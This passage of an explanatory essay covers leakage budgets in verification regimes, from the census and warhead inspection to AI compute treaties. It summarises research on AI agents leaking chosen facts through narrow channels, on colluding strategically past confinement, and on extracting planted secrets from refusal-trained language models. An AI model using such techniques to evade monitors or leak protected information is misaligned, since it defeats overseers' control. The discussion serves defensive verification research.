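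The budget for the first exit reset every day, so leakage could accumulate, as it can under a limit on failures that resets every January. Singling out one person among eight billion takes 33 bits, and a company could in principle collect that many in three days if the same user kept clicking its frames. The second exit's guarantee, at *ε* = 64, allowed one person's data to make an output up to 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> times as likely, so any real protection had to come from the limits on contributions and the size of the crowd.

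Google gave up the scheme because few companies had adopted it. Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* lists Shared Storage among the features to be retired for that reason. PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails* also lists the page-choosing function and dates the announcement to 17 October 2025. Google then scheduled the removal of the retired features for Chrome 150, according to Windows Report's *Google Is Scrapping Privacy Sandbox APIs as Chrome Keeps Third-Party Cookies*.

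Third-party cookies remain available. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) names these cookies and fingerprinting as the main ways to track people across websites, so advertisers had little need for a channel with a leakage budget. The privacy researcher Olejnik notes that Google had also quietly relaxed its protections against fingerprinting that February, and worries about large companies dropping privacy commitments when it suits them.

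### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau must publish detailed population tables while keeping each person's answers confidential. Its researchers tested its older methods of protecting confidentiality by reconstructing individual records from the 2010 tables and matching them with commercial data. They confirmed the identities of about 52 million people, 17% of the population. Critics replied that many of the matches could have occurred by chance. The Bureau nevertheless switched to differential privacy for 2020, with a total *ε* that it called the privacy-loss budget.

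A committee of the Bureau's senior officials, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, chose the number. It rose as users of the data complained about accuracy:

| Tables | Total *ε* |
|---|---|
| Trial version, stricter setting | 4.5 |
| Trial version, April 2021 | 12.2 |
| Final redistricting tables, settings announced June 2021 | 19.61 |

The final figure is the sum of 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. It covers only the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, and later tables had separate budgets.

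Taken literally, a budget of 19.61 guarantees very little privacy. One person's answers may make a given result *e*<sup>19.61</sup> ≈ 330 million times as likely, and the exact bound for differentially private procedures then allows a yes-or-no answer to leak almost its whole bit. The published tables protect people better than this suggests, because the Bureau divided the budget among a huge number of statistics and added separate noise to each. But that protection depends on how an attacker combines the statistics, and the total budget doesn't guarantee it.

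The Bureau's own software added the noise. It added none to some figures, such as each state's total population, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The software also adjusted the noisy counts so that they added up and none was negative, which introduced a different kind of error. Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and their colleagues analysed the trial tables in 2021 and found that the tables tended to undercount places where people of different races or parties lived together. The Bureau raised *ε* partly in response to such complaints.

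Alabama sued to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy, and a panel of three federal judges denied the state's request in June 2021. The Bureau published the redistricting tables that August. In 2025, Republican groups in Florida brought a new court challenge to the method.

### Warheads behind a barrier

The closest equivalent to a compliance verdict comes from nuclear arms control. A country that promises to dismantle nuclear warheads has to convince inspectors that the warheads are real without revealing how they work. A device called an information barrier takes detailed radiation measurements but shows inspectors only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. By design, the device reveals one bit for each property it tests.

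Negotiators could easily agree on a light, but both sides also had to trust the electronics controlling it. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) explain that inspectors could use hidden functions to extract secret measurements, and the warhead's owner could use them to turn on the green light for a fake. They doubt that anyone will ever satisfactorily prove that an electronic barrier has no such functions. The list of properties to test, such as the mass of plutonium, may itself be secret, and a fake might have all of them.

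Their alternative is to scramble the measurement physically, before any electronics record it. The radiation passes through the warhead and then strikes a metal foil whose exact composition only the owner knows. Inspectors compare the resulting spectrum with one measured using the same foil and a warhead they already believe to be genuine. In the experiment, the method distinguished uranium plates from a lead imitation of nearly the same weight. But inspectors see the whole scrambled spectrum instead of a light, and Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge some uncertainty about how much it reveals. Macdonald and Kemp developed their measure of an inspector's learning for protocols like this one.

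*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) combines a secret foil with a barrier simple enough to inspect. The barrier has no software or digital chips, only about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each about a centimetre across. Inspectors can X-ray the parts or take samples apart, and the raw signal reaches only 15 of the parts. A modern chip, by comparison, has millions of parts, too small for X-rays to resolve. Others have proposed using 1980s computers instead, but those still run software that someone would have to check.

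The device fires pulses of neutrons at the object and times their arrival, which depends on their energy. It discards everything outside agreed time windows and displays the number of neutrons inside a window on a row of lights. In the test, one window covered an energy at which uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly, and the other covered an energy at which it does not. The ratio of the two counting rates was 0.372 for enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium. The difference was six times the statistical uncertainty, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

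This barrier is easier to trust than a digital one, but it releases more information. One of the team's photographs shows a counter reading 11,699, and a counter that can display numbers that high can carry more than 13 bits. Inspectors receive two such counts, whereas the older designs gave them a light. The foil has to hide whatever the counts would otherwise reveal about the warhead.

Kowitt and colleagues leave several problems open. Someone could tamper with a part at the factory or during shipping, and the team has not worked out a procedure for certifying the parts. Its analysis does not cover the detector, cables or power supply. The neutron source's count rate varied by more than 15% within a day, and the main result uses only the two steady days. The team has not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on fakes with the right materials in the wrong shape.

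No treaty calls for the device either. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and it counted deployed warheads without checking what was inside them. No state has yet proved to another, under an arms control agreement, that it has dismantled a warhead.

### Physical limits and promises

| Limit | What enforces it | Who can relax it alone | Status |
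|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second on military computers | delays, tests and audits | the US government | replaced by a blank |
| 32 bits on a cloud processor | the processor's circuits | nobody, once a session starts | simulated |
| Privacy Budget for fingerprinting | browser software | Google | never implemented |
| 12 bits a day from Shared Storage | browser software | Google | retired |
| *ε* = 19.61 for census tables | the Bureau's software | the Bureau, before publication | used in 2021 |
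| Two neutron counts per warhead test | an analogue circuit | nobody, if both sides guard it | laboratory test |

Only the cloud processor and the analogue barrier have physical limits, and both are still at the research stage. The other four limits were promises that an organisation could revise. The Defense Department and Google stopped using their numerical limits, and the Census Bureau raised its limit to more than four times its strictest trial setting before it published anything.

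The Census Bureau kept to its privacy budget for the intended use partly because it had to meet the limit only once. After it published the redistricting tables, nobody could weaken the noise in them, although every further table added to the total privacy loss. A verdict stream is harder to protect because someone has to keep to the limit every day for years. Google's experience suggests that a limit controlled by one party lasts only as long as that party wants it.

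None of these cases involved two rivals bargaining over a number of bits. The Defense Department, Google and the Census Bureau each set limits for systems under their own authority, and the cloud processor's limit would come from its maker or user. The warhead designs assume two governments that distrust each other, but their designers started from what inspectors need to see, and that determined the number of bits.

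## How negotiators could set a leakage budget

A number of bits means little to a government until it knows how much easier those bits would make it for a rival to guess a particular secret. The Prover can start from the guess and work back to the bits:

1. List the secrets that the verdicts could reveal.
2. For each one, estimate the chance *p* that the Verifier could already guess it in one try.
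3. Decide on the highest chance *r* that would be tolerable.
4. Convert the gap between *p* and *r* into bits.

A stream with a min-capacity of *B* bits can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 2<sup>*B*</sup>, so the largest tolerable leak is

*B* = log<sub>2</sub> ( *r* / *p* )

The table applies this to the data centre with 1,024 levels. The tolerable chances are examples, and the present chances are correct if the Verifier considers every possibility equally likely.

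| Secret | Chance now | Tolerable chance | Tolerable leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 in 2<sup>10.7 trillion</sup> | 1 in a billion | 10.7 trillion bits |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> | 1 in 2<sup>80</sup> | 176 bits |
| Start date of the next large training run | 1 in 365 | 5% | 4.2 bits |
| Compute level on one day | 1 in 1,024 | 1% | 3.4 bits |
| Fleet size, in 16 classes | 1 in 16 | 25% | 2 bits |
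| Whether a secret project is under way | 50% | 60% | 0.26 bits |

A limit of 45 bits a year, which allows for two failures and four missing verdicts, is safe for the long secrets. That is a negligible fraction of the model weights. Leaking 45 bits can multiply the chance of guessing a secret by up to 35 trillion, but the chance of guessing the key would still be at most 1 in 2<sup>211</sup>. But a day's compute level contains only 10 bits, so the yearly limit by itself doesn't stop the Verifier from learning it exactly.

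The second step is the hardest, because the Prover can't see what the Verifier knows. Macdonald and Kemp expect that the owner of a warhead will usually have to guess it. Each time the Verifier halves the list of possible levels, the tolerable leak shrinks by one bit. If electricity records have already narrowed the level to 64 possibilities, the Verifier has a 1.6% chance of guessing it. A Prover who wanted to keep that chance below 1% can't tolerate any leak, and must either accept a higher chance or refuse the verdicts.

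The tolerable chance is an average, so a 1% limit still permits rare histories that reveal the level for certain. The formula applies only to min-capacity. If the budget limited mutual information instead, as in the ledger by Yuan and colleagues, keeping the chance to 1% would allow only about 0.02 bits, rather than 3.4.

### Separate limits for short secrets

Negotiators can protect a short secret by restricting what each verdict is computed from. Suppose the device receives one day's records, issues one verdict and then has its memory wiped. Only that verdict can depend directly on that day's load. It can be "pass", "fail" or missing, so it leaks at most log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.6 bits about the level, even if someone has tampered with the device. The Verifier's chance of guessing the level rises from 1 in 1,024 to at most 3 in 1,024, well below the 1% limit. Without the wipe, a tampered device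 could store the level and reveal it through its verdicts over the following months.

Wiping the device doesn't protect a secret that stays the same from day to day. If a training run holds the load at one level for 60 days, the device receives the same number 60 times and could reveal a different part of it each day. Even with at most two failures and four gaps, 60 days of verdicts can carry about 30 bits, three times what is needed to reveal the number.

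Negotiators can protect lasting secrets by keeping them away from the device. If the check depends only on whether the fleet is below an agreed maximum, the device should receive that yes-or-no fact instead of the chip count. Processing this fact can't add information about the count, so the whole stream of verdicts leaks at most 1 bit about the count through it. The loads may still give a hint, since 50,000 busy chips require a fleet of at least 50,000.

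Even one error-free verdict is too many for a secret with only two possible values, because it can leak 1 bit and the table allows 0.26. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains why such small leaks deserve attention. If the sender can choose what to leak and the receiver knows which fact to expect, they can use all the remaining capacity on the most damaging fact, whereas an ordinary program has no reason to leak that fact in particular.

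He concludes that a limit on leakage also limits harm only if the sender doesn't choose strategically, the two parties have no way to settle on a damaging fact, or the capacity is below that fact's entropy. His subject is AI agents that learn to cooperate, but a Verifier who secretly programmed a device would also violate the first two conditions. The third condition gives less protection than it seems to, because half a bit is less than the entropy of a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, yet it can raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 71%.

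### Terms that negotiators have to fix

**Period.** An allowance of two failures and four gaps that resets every January permits a leak of about 450 bits over ten years. The same allowance for the whole decade permits about 65 bits, but a few early breakdowns could use it up. The right period depends on how fast the secret changes. *Observer-Quotient Security* describes a method, designed for encryption, of keeping a running total of the uncertainty about a secret, which rises when the secret changes and falls with each leak. A daily load can add up to 10 bits of uncertainty every day. A fleet that moves up by at most one size class a year adds at most 1 bit a year, so a yearly budget of 2 bits would eventually exhaust the uncertainty. Secrets that change this slowly need a limit that covers the agreement's whole life.

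**Sites.** A limit for each site lets the total grow whenever the Prover builds another one. For ten sites like the one in the example, the yearly figures are:

| Arrangement | Bits per year |
|---|---|
| Each site has its own allowance of two failures and four gaps | 454 |
| The ten sites share one such allowance | 65 |
| The ten sites send a single combined verdict each day | 45 |

A shared allowance requires more reliable equipment. If each device broke down on one day in a thousand, ten honest sites would together reach a fourth gap in about half of all years. A combined verdict doesn't show which site failed, so the Verifier would need a way to find out. Negotiators could also leave out small sites. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months.

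If unused allowances carried over from year to year, four years without a fault would leave ten failures and twenty gaps for the fifth. That year's verdicts could leak about 171 bits, almost four times the usual limit and nearly all of the table's limit for the encryption key. Letting unused allowances expire avoids this.

**Fault charges.** The parties have to charge all 45 bits at the start of the year, even if no fault occurs, because a year of passes is one of the histories that the limit counts. If they charged only for actual faults and used the rest for other reports, the total leakage could exceed the budget. Any investigation of a fault needs its own charge.

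If monitoring stopped when the leakage budget ran out, a Prover who wanted to cheat would have a reason to use up the budget by causing faults. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) describes a more gradual response, used in a program that controls what an AI assistant reveals about its user to outside services. When a message would exceed the program's budget, the program tries a vaguer version, then a standard phrase, then a blank, and sends nothing if none of these fits.

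The data centre could similarly switch from daily verdicts to one final verdict on 31 December covering the rest of the year, which adds only 1 bit to the 45. The treaty should also specify what a refusal means. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can instead make the refusal itself a breach.

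Two allied Verifiers who receive copies of the same stream learn at most 45 bits between them. If each has its own device with its own faults, they could learn up to 90. Xie and Li therefore use one budget for all recipients. In their tests, a single recipient guessed the secret 1.2% of the time, and eight who pooled what they had received guessed it 11.9% of the time. Under four rival systems that kept no running total, four recipients together guessed it between 33.6% and 71.5% of the time.

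Xie and Li also deduct up to four times as much from the budget for recipients they trust less. This would be awkward in a treaty, because the Prover would have to publicly rank other governments by how much it trusts them. It is simpler to assume that all Verifiers share everything with each other and with governments that have since left the agreement.

### What smaller budgets cost the Verifier

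A tighter budget usually means fewer verdicts, so the Verifier waits longer to learn of a breach. The table assumes that each verdict reports whether every day since the previous verdict was within the cap, and that two failures and four gaps are allowed. The last row has only one verdict, which can be "pass", "fail" or missing.

| Frequency | Bits per year | Average wait after a breach begins | Time that the permitted gaps could hide |
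|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 45 | 1 day | 4 days |
| Weekly | 28 | 4 days | 4 weeks |
| Monthly | 15 | 16 days | 4 months |
| Yearly | 1.6 | 183 days | the whole year |

How much the wait matters depends on what a violator could gain during it. In the running example, the cap is level 1,000 and the site's maximum is 1,024. A Prover running at the maximum for 183 days would gain only 4.4 days' worth of computing at the cap, so a yearly verdict might be enough. If the cap were level 500, the Prover would gain 192 days' worth over the same wait. The Verifier therefore has a much better case for daily verdicts when the cap is far below the site's maximum.

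Coarser verdicts can weaken detection without reducing leakage. If a monthly verdict reported only whether the average load was within the cap, a Prover could run at level 1,024 for 29 days, drop to level 304 on the thirtieth and pass. A monthly verdict on whether every day was within the cap would catch this, and it also leaks at most 1 bit. The parties should therefore choose the most useful question for each verdict they allow.

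Spot checks reduce leakage in another way, by leaving most days unchecked. If a public lottery picks the days after they have passed, the choice of dates reveals nothing about the load:

| Days checked per year | Bits per year | Chance of catching a 10-day breach | Chance of catching a 30-day breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 8% |
| 12 | 12 | 29% | 65% |
| 52 | 52 | 79% | 99% |
| 365 | 365 | 100% | 100% |

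The Verifier may not need to be certain of detecting a breach. Cankaya's draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the Prover would lose four times as much from exposure as it would gain from a ten-day breach, a detection chance above 25% is enough, and 12 checks a year provide it.

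These figures assume that the device measures the load correctly. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a Verifier could miss if it saw only electricity use. In the worst case, the hidden computing was 1.16 times the most the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. Letting the Verifier also rerun the declared work under known conditions, together with other restrictions on the Prover, could reduce the figure to 0.059.

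Better detection thus required a closer look at the Prover's work. The Verifier can still receive only "pass" or "fail" if the rerun takes place in a sealed environment, but the Prover then has to trust the seal.

### When assurance threatens security

Political scientists have studied the same conflict in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a deal must make cheating visible enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If no level of access does both, the states will not agree.

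In their model, one state may try to arm in secret, period after period, while the other watches. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, secret arming doesn't pay if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that the effort succeeds in one period, *τ* the chance that the other side detects it, *k* its cost, and *G* the gain from success compared with being caught. *S* is the value the deal creates, which the other side can offer as a reward and withdraw as a punishment. The bracket on the left follows from the fact that the reward ends either when the new weapons appear or when monitors detect the effort.

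As an example with invented numbers, suppose each period is a 30-day month, with *λ* = 10%, *S* = 10 and *k* = 1. The detection chance must then be at least 11% if *G* is 30, and at least 44% if *G* is 60. If the secret effort breaks the compute cap on ten days a month, one spot check a month would catch it 33% of the time and two would catch it 56% of the time. Doubling the prize therefore doubles the checks needed, which raises the leak from 12 bits a year to 24. If the Prover can tolerate only 15 bits a year, this kind of check can't support a deal when *G* is 60.

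Coe and Vaynman find the conflict in several historical negotiations:

- **Iraq after the Gulf War.** Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.
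- **Europe between the world wars.** Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material were. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.
- **Missiles in the 1980s.** The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided that it couldn't accept them itself. The treaty of 1987 used narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones.

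The secrets in the first two cases were short. Whether Britain's stores were nearly empty is a yes-or-no question, and a few bits could have conveyed Saddam's whereabouts on a given night. The missile sensor gave something close to a compliance verdict, and it helped because it changed what inspectors saw while still letting them check compliance.

The evidence on what leaders feared is stronger than the evidence on whether those fears alone prevented agreement. Leaders can also change their minds: Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections partly because they concluded that the military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence. How high a chance of a correct guess to tolerate is therefore a political judgement, and new leaders may revise it.

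### How much leakage is tolerable

Some designers want to release almost nothing. Cankaya would disclose only what both sides have agreed on in advance, and would not let confidential data leave the site even in encrypted form. Schroeder de Witt argues that a few well-chosen bits can cause most of the harm, which supports this caution. A government also has reason to start with a strict limit and relax it later, because it can't undo a leak.

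Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would allow far more openness. By default, the other side could see most algorithmic secrets. The Iraqi case gives the best reason to consider this. Iraq protected its secrets, failed to prove that it had disarmed and was invaded. A Prover who counts only the bits it might lose ignores the risk that its rival will assume the worst. Openness also makes it easier to check rules that nobody has yet turned into yes-or-no questions.

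Part of the disagreement arises because people have secrets of different lengths in mind. A link that leaked 1,000 bits per second would take about 250 years to leak the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each. Someone worried about stolen weights could reasonably accept that rate. But the same link would use up a 45-bit yearly budget in about a twentieth of a second, and an important idea for training models may also be short enough to leak quickly.

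The two positions could lead to different treaties for different pairs of states. Vaynman (2026) argues in a book on arms control that political upheaval can make agreements possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to add light monitoring, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The United States and China might want a different leakage budget after a change of leadership.

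Starting with a low budget and a set review date seems safer, provided the budget allows enough verdicts to deter cheating. If it does not allow enough, better equipment may help more than a higher limit. Harack and colleagues expect that early research could reduce both the cost of verification and states' worries about security.

### Undisclosed values and unequal states

The four-step procedure produces a document that a government would not want to show its rival. The list of secrets shows a rival where to look, the present chances reveal what the Prover thinks the Verifier has already found out, and the tolerable chances show which secrets matter most. Macdonald and Kemp suggest that the owner of a warhead weight each property and add up the weighted leaks. They doubt the owner would share the weights with an inspector, because the weights are sensitive too.

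Negotiators can bargain over reporting rules instead of secrets. Each side privately calculates how much each rule on a list could leak, then says which rules it accepts. They can also bargain over the factor by which the verdicts may improve an observer's chance of guessing a secret. Xie and Li use a cap of 4 bits in their tests, which allows that chance to rise up to sixteenfold and doesn't require anyone to state what it was at the start.

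Keeping values secret makes bluffing possible. A Prover can exaggerate the danger of a verdict to escape monitoring, and the Verifier can't easily distinguish this from honest concern. If both sides must follow the same rule, a side that exaggerates also gets less information about the other.

However, the same rules affect open and closed states differently. A leaked bit does more damage to an open state if public records have already narrowed its load to eight possible levels than to a closed state whose load could still be at any of 1,024. Yet the closed state may fear inspections more, because it has more left to hide. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage to the Soviet Union, so it favoured cooperative monitoring while the Soviet Union resisted.

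Negotiators could instead equalise the final risk. If both states accepted a 25% chance of a correct guess, the open state could leak 1 bit and the closed state 8. The closed state would probably object that this rule made it reveal more for having kept its secrets better. Both would also have to agree on what each already knew about the other, which neither would want to disclose.

An analysis in War on the Rocks, a security-policy publication, lists preserving "parity and symmetry" among the assumptions about arms control worth reconsidering. Equal reporting rules are still the easiest to negotiate and explain. A state with one large data centre and a state with twenty small ones could agree on the same national limit, but the state with twenty would then need to combine its verdicts or buy more reliable devices, and might reasonably ask for something in return.

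## How both sides could check that the budget is kept

Suppose the two governments have agreed on 45 bits a year for the data centre with 1,024 levels. The limit could still fail if the ledger's totals were wrong, if an entry understated the true leak, or if information left the building without appearing in the ledger. A proof can show that the totals are correct, but the other two problems also require tests, an analysis of the verdict program and guards on the building.

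### A ledger that nobody can quietly change

OCELOT, the program by Xie and Li that limits what an AI assistant reveals about its user, leaves its accounts to a simple checker that contains no AI. Each outgoing message goes through these steps:

1. A small AI model marks the sensitive parts of the message and proposes how to disguise them, for instance by making a date less precise.
2. The checker looks up the charge for each disguise, in bits of min-entropy leakage, in a table that the designers fixed beforehand. If the model has left a sensitive field unmarked, the checker assumes the worst case.
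3. The checker adds the charge to the running total. If the new total is within the budget, the message goes out and the checker signs a new ledger entry. Otherwise it tries a vaguer version.

The recorded total stays within the budget because it starts at zero and the checker never approves a message that would take it over the limit. This holds even if an attacker controls the AI model, because the model cannot change the table or the sum.

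Xie and Li ran OCELOT on 4,517 test tasks, five times each, and none of the 22,585 runs went over the limit. Four rival systems that kept no running total exceeded 4 bits in 16% to 53% of runs. Since the proof already guarantees that the total stays within the limit, OCELOT's results mainly show that the software follows the design.

Each ledger entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so changing, inserting or reordering entries would produce a hash mismatch. To hide such a change, someone would have to forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash, and cryptographers consider both infeasible.

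Rival governments would need more than this. The newest entry has no successor, so someone could delete entries from the end of the chain without breaking a link. And whoever has the signing key could rewrite the whole ledger. Xie and Li can trust the machine that holds the key because it belongs to the user. Two governments could instead keep separate copies and exchange the latest hash every day.

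The data centre's ledger could be very short, since a single entry in January covers the whole year's verdicts.

### Whether the charges are high enough

Xie and Li state plainly that they have no theorem about their charges. To set them, they had two AI models try to guess secrets from disguised messages, and chose charges meant to cover the leak in 95% of cases. They then repeated the test with two stronger models:

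| Test | Share of cases in which the charge covered the leak |
|---|---|
| Models used to set the charges | 96.6% |
| Stronger models | 92.1% |
| Stronger models, with a safety margin and a second check | 95.3% |
| Stronger models, on 200 tasks written by people | 89.4% |

The shortfalls averaged only 0.06 bits, but they can accumulate over many messages. If each charge has a 5% chance of being too low, the proven confidence in a total of *n* charges is 1 − 0.05*n*, which reaches zero at 20 charges. A recipient can also store the messages and analyse them years later with a better model.

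Whether runs stay within the limit can depend heavily on how the charges are set. In one experiment, Xie and Li removed the worst-case rule for unmarked fields but added up the charges in the same way, and 14.3% of runs went over the limit.

Counting the possible verdicts avoids both problems. A verdict with three possible forms leaks at most 1.6 bits, however clever the reader is. This limit does depend on facts about the device, such as whether it really has only three outputs and whether its memory is empty each morning.

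Cankaya's draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how an inspector could check the memory. The inspector fills it completely with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces, which the device must return within a time limit. A device that had kept an old secret would not have room for all the new data. The draft estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of AI servers, and hours for their solid-state drives.

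### Estimating a leak by experiment

If nobody can fully analyse a device, testers can feed it invented loads and record what comes out. The simplest method counts how often each output follows each load and calculates the mutual information from these frequencies. Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow*, explain that the result is biased, because chance differences between loads can look like leakage. For *n* test runs of a whole system, their correction works out to

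bias ≈ (*filled cells* − *rows* − *columns* + 1) / (2*n* ln 2) bits

where the filled cells are the nonzero entries in the channel table. Consider a device that ignores the load and tosses a coin. Its table has 1,024 rows, 2 columns and 2,048 filled cells. After 10,000 runs it would seem to leak between 0.07 and 0.08 bits, nearly half as much as the real verdict, although it leaks nothing.

Biondi and colleagues subtract the expected bias and calculate a confidence interval. For the error-free device, with equal odds on every level, their variance formula implies that measuring the 0.16 bits of mutual information to within 0.05 bits at 95% confidence would take about 1,000 runs, and to within 0.01 bits about 25,000. They also report that LeakWatch, a leading tool for such tests, miscalculated the bias when the tester already knew the prior. That is a reason for the two governments to use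 separately written software.

Min-entropy leakage is harder to measure when there are many possible outputs. LeakWatch needs far more runs than the channel table has cells. If the Verifier can time the data centre's verdicts to the second, that table has about 177 million cells.

In *F-BLEAU*, Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) use machine learning to train a program to guess the secret from the output, then measure its error rate. The lowest error rate any guesser could achieve, called the *Bayes risk*, gives the best possible chance of a correct guess after seeing the output, and so the min-entropy leakage. One of their programs, the nearest-neighbour guesser, finds the most similar output in its training data and names the secret that produced it. This works well when similar outputs tend to come from the same secret, as with running times. For a simulated system with 100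 secrets and 10,000 outputs, the nearest-neighbour guesser came within 5% of the Bayes risk after 333 examples, while counting needed 35,016. With more noise, both needed about 153,000. In a contrived system where neighbouring outputs always came from different secrets, counting needed fewer examples.

Cherubin and colleagues stress that no estimator is guaranteed to be accurate on every system after a fixed number of tests. They recommend trying several and using the one whose estimates settle fastest. No guesser can beat the best possible one, so the measured leakage is a lower limit on the true leakage, apart from sampling error.

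An estimated error rate can be close to the true one and still fail to reveal a leak. In another simulated system, the best guess is wrong 97.9% of the time and a blind guess 99% of the time. The estimates came within 5% of the true error rate after five examples. An estimate of 99% would also be within 5%, but it would imply no leakage, when the true leakage is about 1 bit. In the data centre, one verdict raises the chance of naming the level from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024, and measuring the higher chance to within 10% would take about 200,000 test guesses.

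### Auditing the noise

If the verdicts contain differential-privacy noise, the parties may want to test whether the noise is as strong as the stated *ε* implies. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that programming errors and faulty analyses can make a stated guarantee wrong. In a typical audit, the tester inserts marked records at random, runs the procedure and guesses which records went in. The more guesses are right, the larger the actual *ε* must be.

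Early audits repeated the whole procedure many times. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) showed how to insert many marked records into a single run. In one idealised example, the tester gets 1,439 of 1,510 guesses right. For randomised response, that success rate would correspond to an *ε* of about 3.0. After allowing for luck and the small failure probability *δ*, the method proves that *ε* is at least 2.675.

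*UniAud* (2025) points out that the number of observations limits how large an *ε* an audit can prove, even if every guess is right. For example, a tester could set the load above or below the cap at random each day for a year, and guess which it was from the verdict. The data centre's error-free device has no finite *ε*, but 365 correct guesses in a row would prove only that *ε* is at least 4.8, with 95% confidence.

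These audits prove a lower bound on the leak, but the Prover wants an upper bound. A low result may mean only that the tester guessed badly. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used a better guessing method on image classifiers and raised the proven *ε* by up to three times.

Auditors can also overstate what they have proven, because some calculate the result for several numbers of guesses and report the highest. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) repeated one such experiment with 5,000 marked records and corrected for this choice. The proven *ε* fell by 34% when the stated value was 1, and by 13% when it was 8.

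### What a clean result still allows

In the tests of ADLER, the system that keeps a leakage ledger for written answers, none of 48 answers written under a budget revealed the hidden code. If a system leaks at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A system that leaks in 6% of cases would pass all 48 trials about 5% of the time, so passing them all rules out only leak rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence.

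| Trials without a leak | Highest leak rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 365 | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The figures assume that the trials are a random sample of real use. That is a poor assumption if the Verifier has tampered with the device, because the Verifier could have chosen a trigger that random tests will almost never hit.

Sampling can easily miss a rare trigger. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) planted invented secrets in language models and also trained the models to refuse requests for those secrets. They tried all 4,096 prompts on a fixed list for each of 48 combinations of secret and model, and at least one prompt revealed the secret in 30 of them. A tester who tried only 256 random prompts would have found no prompt that revealed the secret in 41% of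 those 30 combinations, on average. When just one prompt works, the tester has to try 3,892 of the 4,096 for a 95% chance of finding it.

Trying the whole list gives a definite answer, but only for that list and those running conditions. When Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, the verdict changed for one of the 48 combinations.

### Counting what a program can output

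A verdict program can be simple enough to test on every possible input. For example, an analyst can run the data centre's daily check on all 1,024 levels and see that it produces only "pass" and "fail". This proves that its min-capacity is 1 bit, with no sampling error.

A year has 1,024<sup>365</sup> possible sequences of loads, far too many to try. But to enforce an allowance of two failures and four missing verdicts, the program only has to remember how many of each have occurred, which gives 3 × 5 = 15 possible states. Let *N*<sub>*t*</sub>(*f*, *g*) be the number of histories with *f* failures and *g* gaps after *t* days. Each new day brings a pass, a failure or a gap, so

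*N*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*f*, *g*) = *N*<sub>*t*</sub>(*f*, *g*) + *N*<sub>*t*</sub>(*f* − 1, *g*) + *N*<sub>*t*</sub>(*f*, *g* − 1)

with *N*<sub>0</sub>(0, 0) = 1 and every other starting value zero. After 365 steps the 15 numbers add up to the 48 trillion histories behind the 45-bit limit. Both governments can repeat this calculation in a spreadsheet.

For longer programs that make no random choices, software can do the counting. Biondi and colleagues describe tools that translate a program into logical constraints and count the outputs that satisfy them. Some of these tools can handle thousands of lines of ordinary code. Programs that make random choices are harder to analyse, because an exact analysis has to follow every possible run and add up the probabilities. Biondi and colleagues' own tool, HyLeak, analyses some parts of a program exactly and estimates the rest from samples.

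No method is likely to work efficiently for every program. Feng and Stiller prove that the general problem of certifying that no prompt up to a given length makes a program leak is *co-NP-complete*. Anyone can demonstrate a leak by running the prompt that causes it, but there is in general no short proof that a program has no leaks, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

Negotiators can avoid the hard cases by keeping the verdict program small. They can also put a simple filter after a complicated program, as Rowstron does with his AI auditor, and count only the bits the filter lets through.

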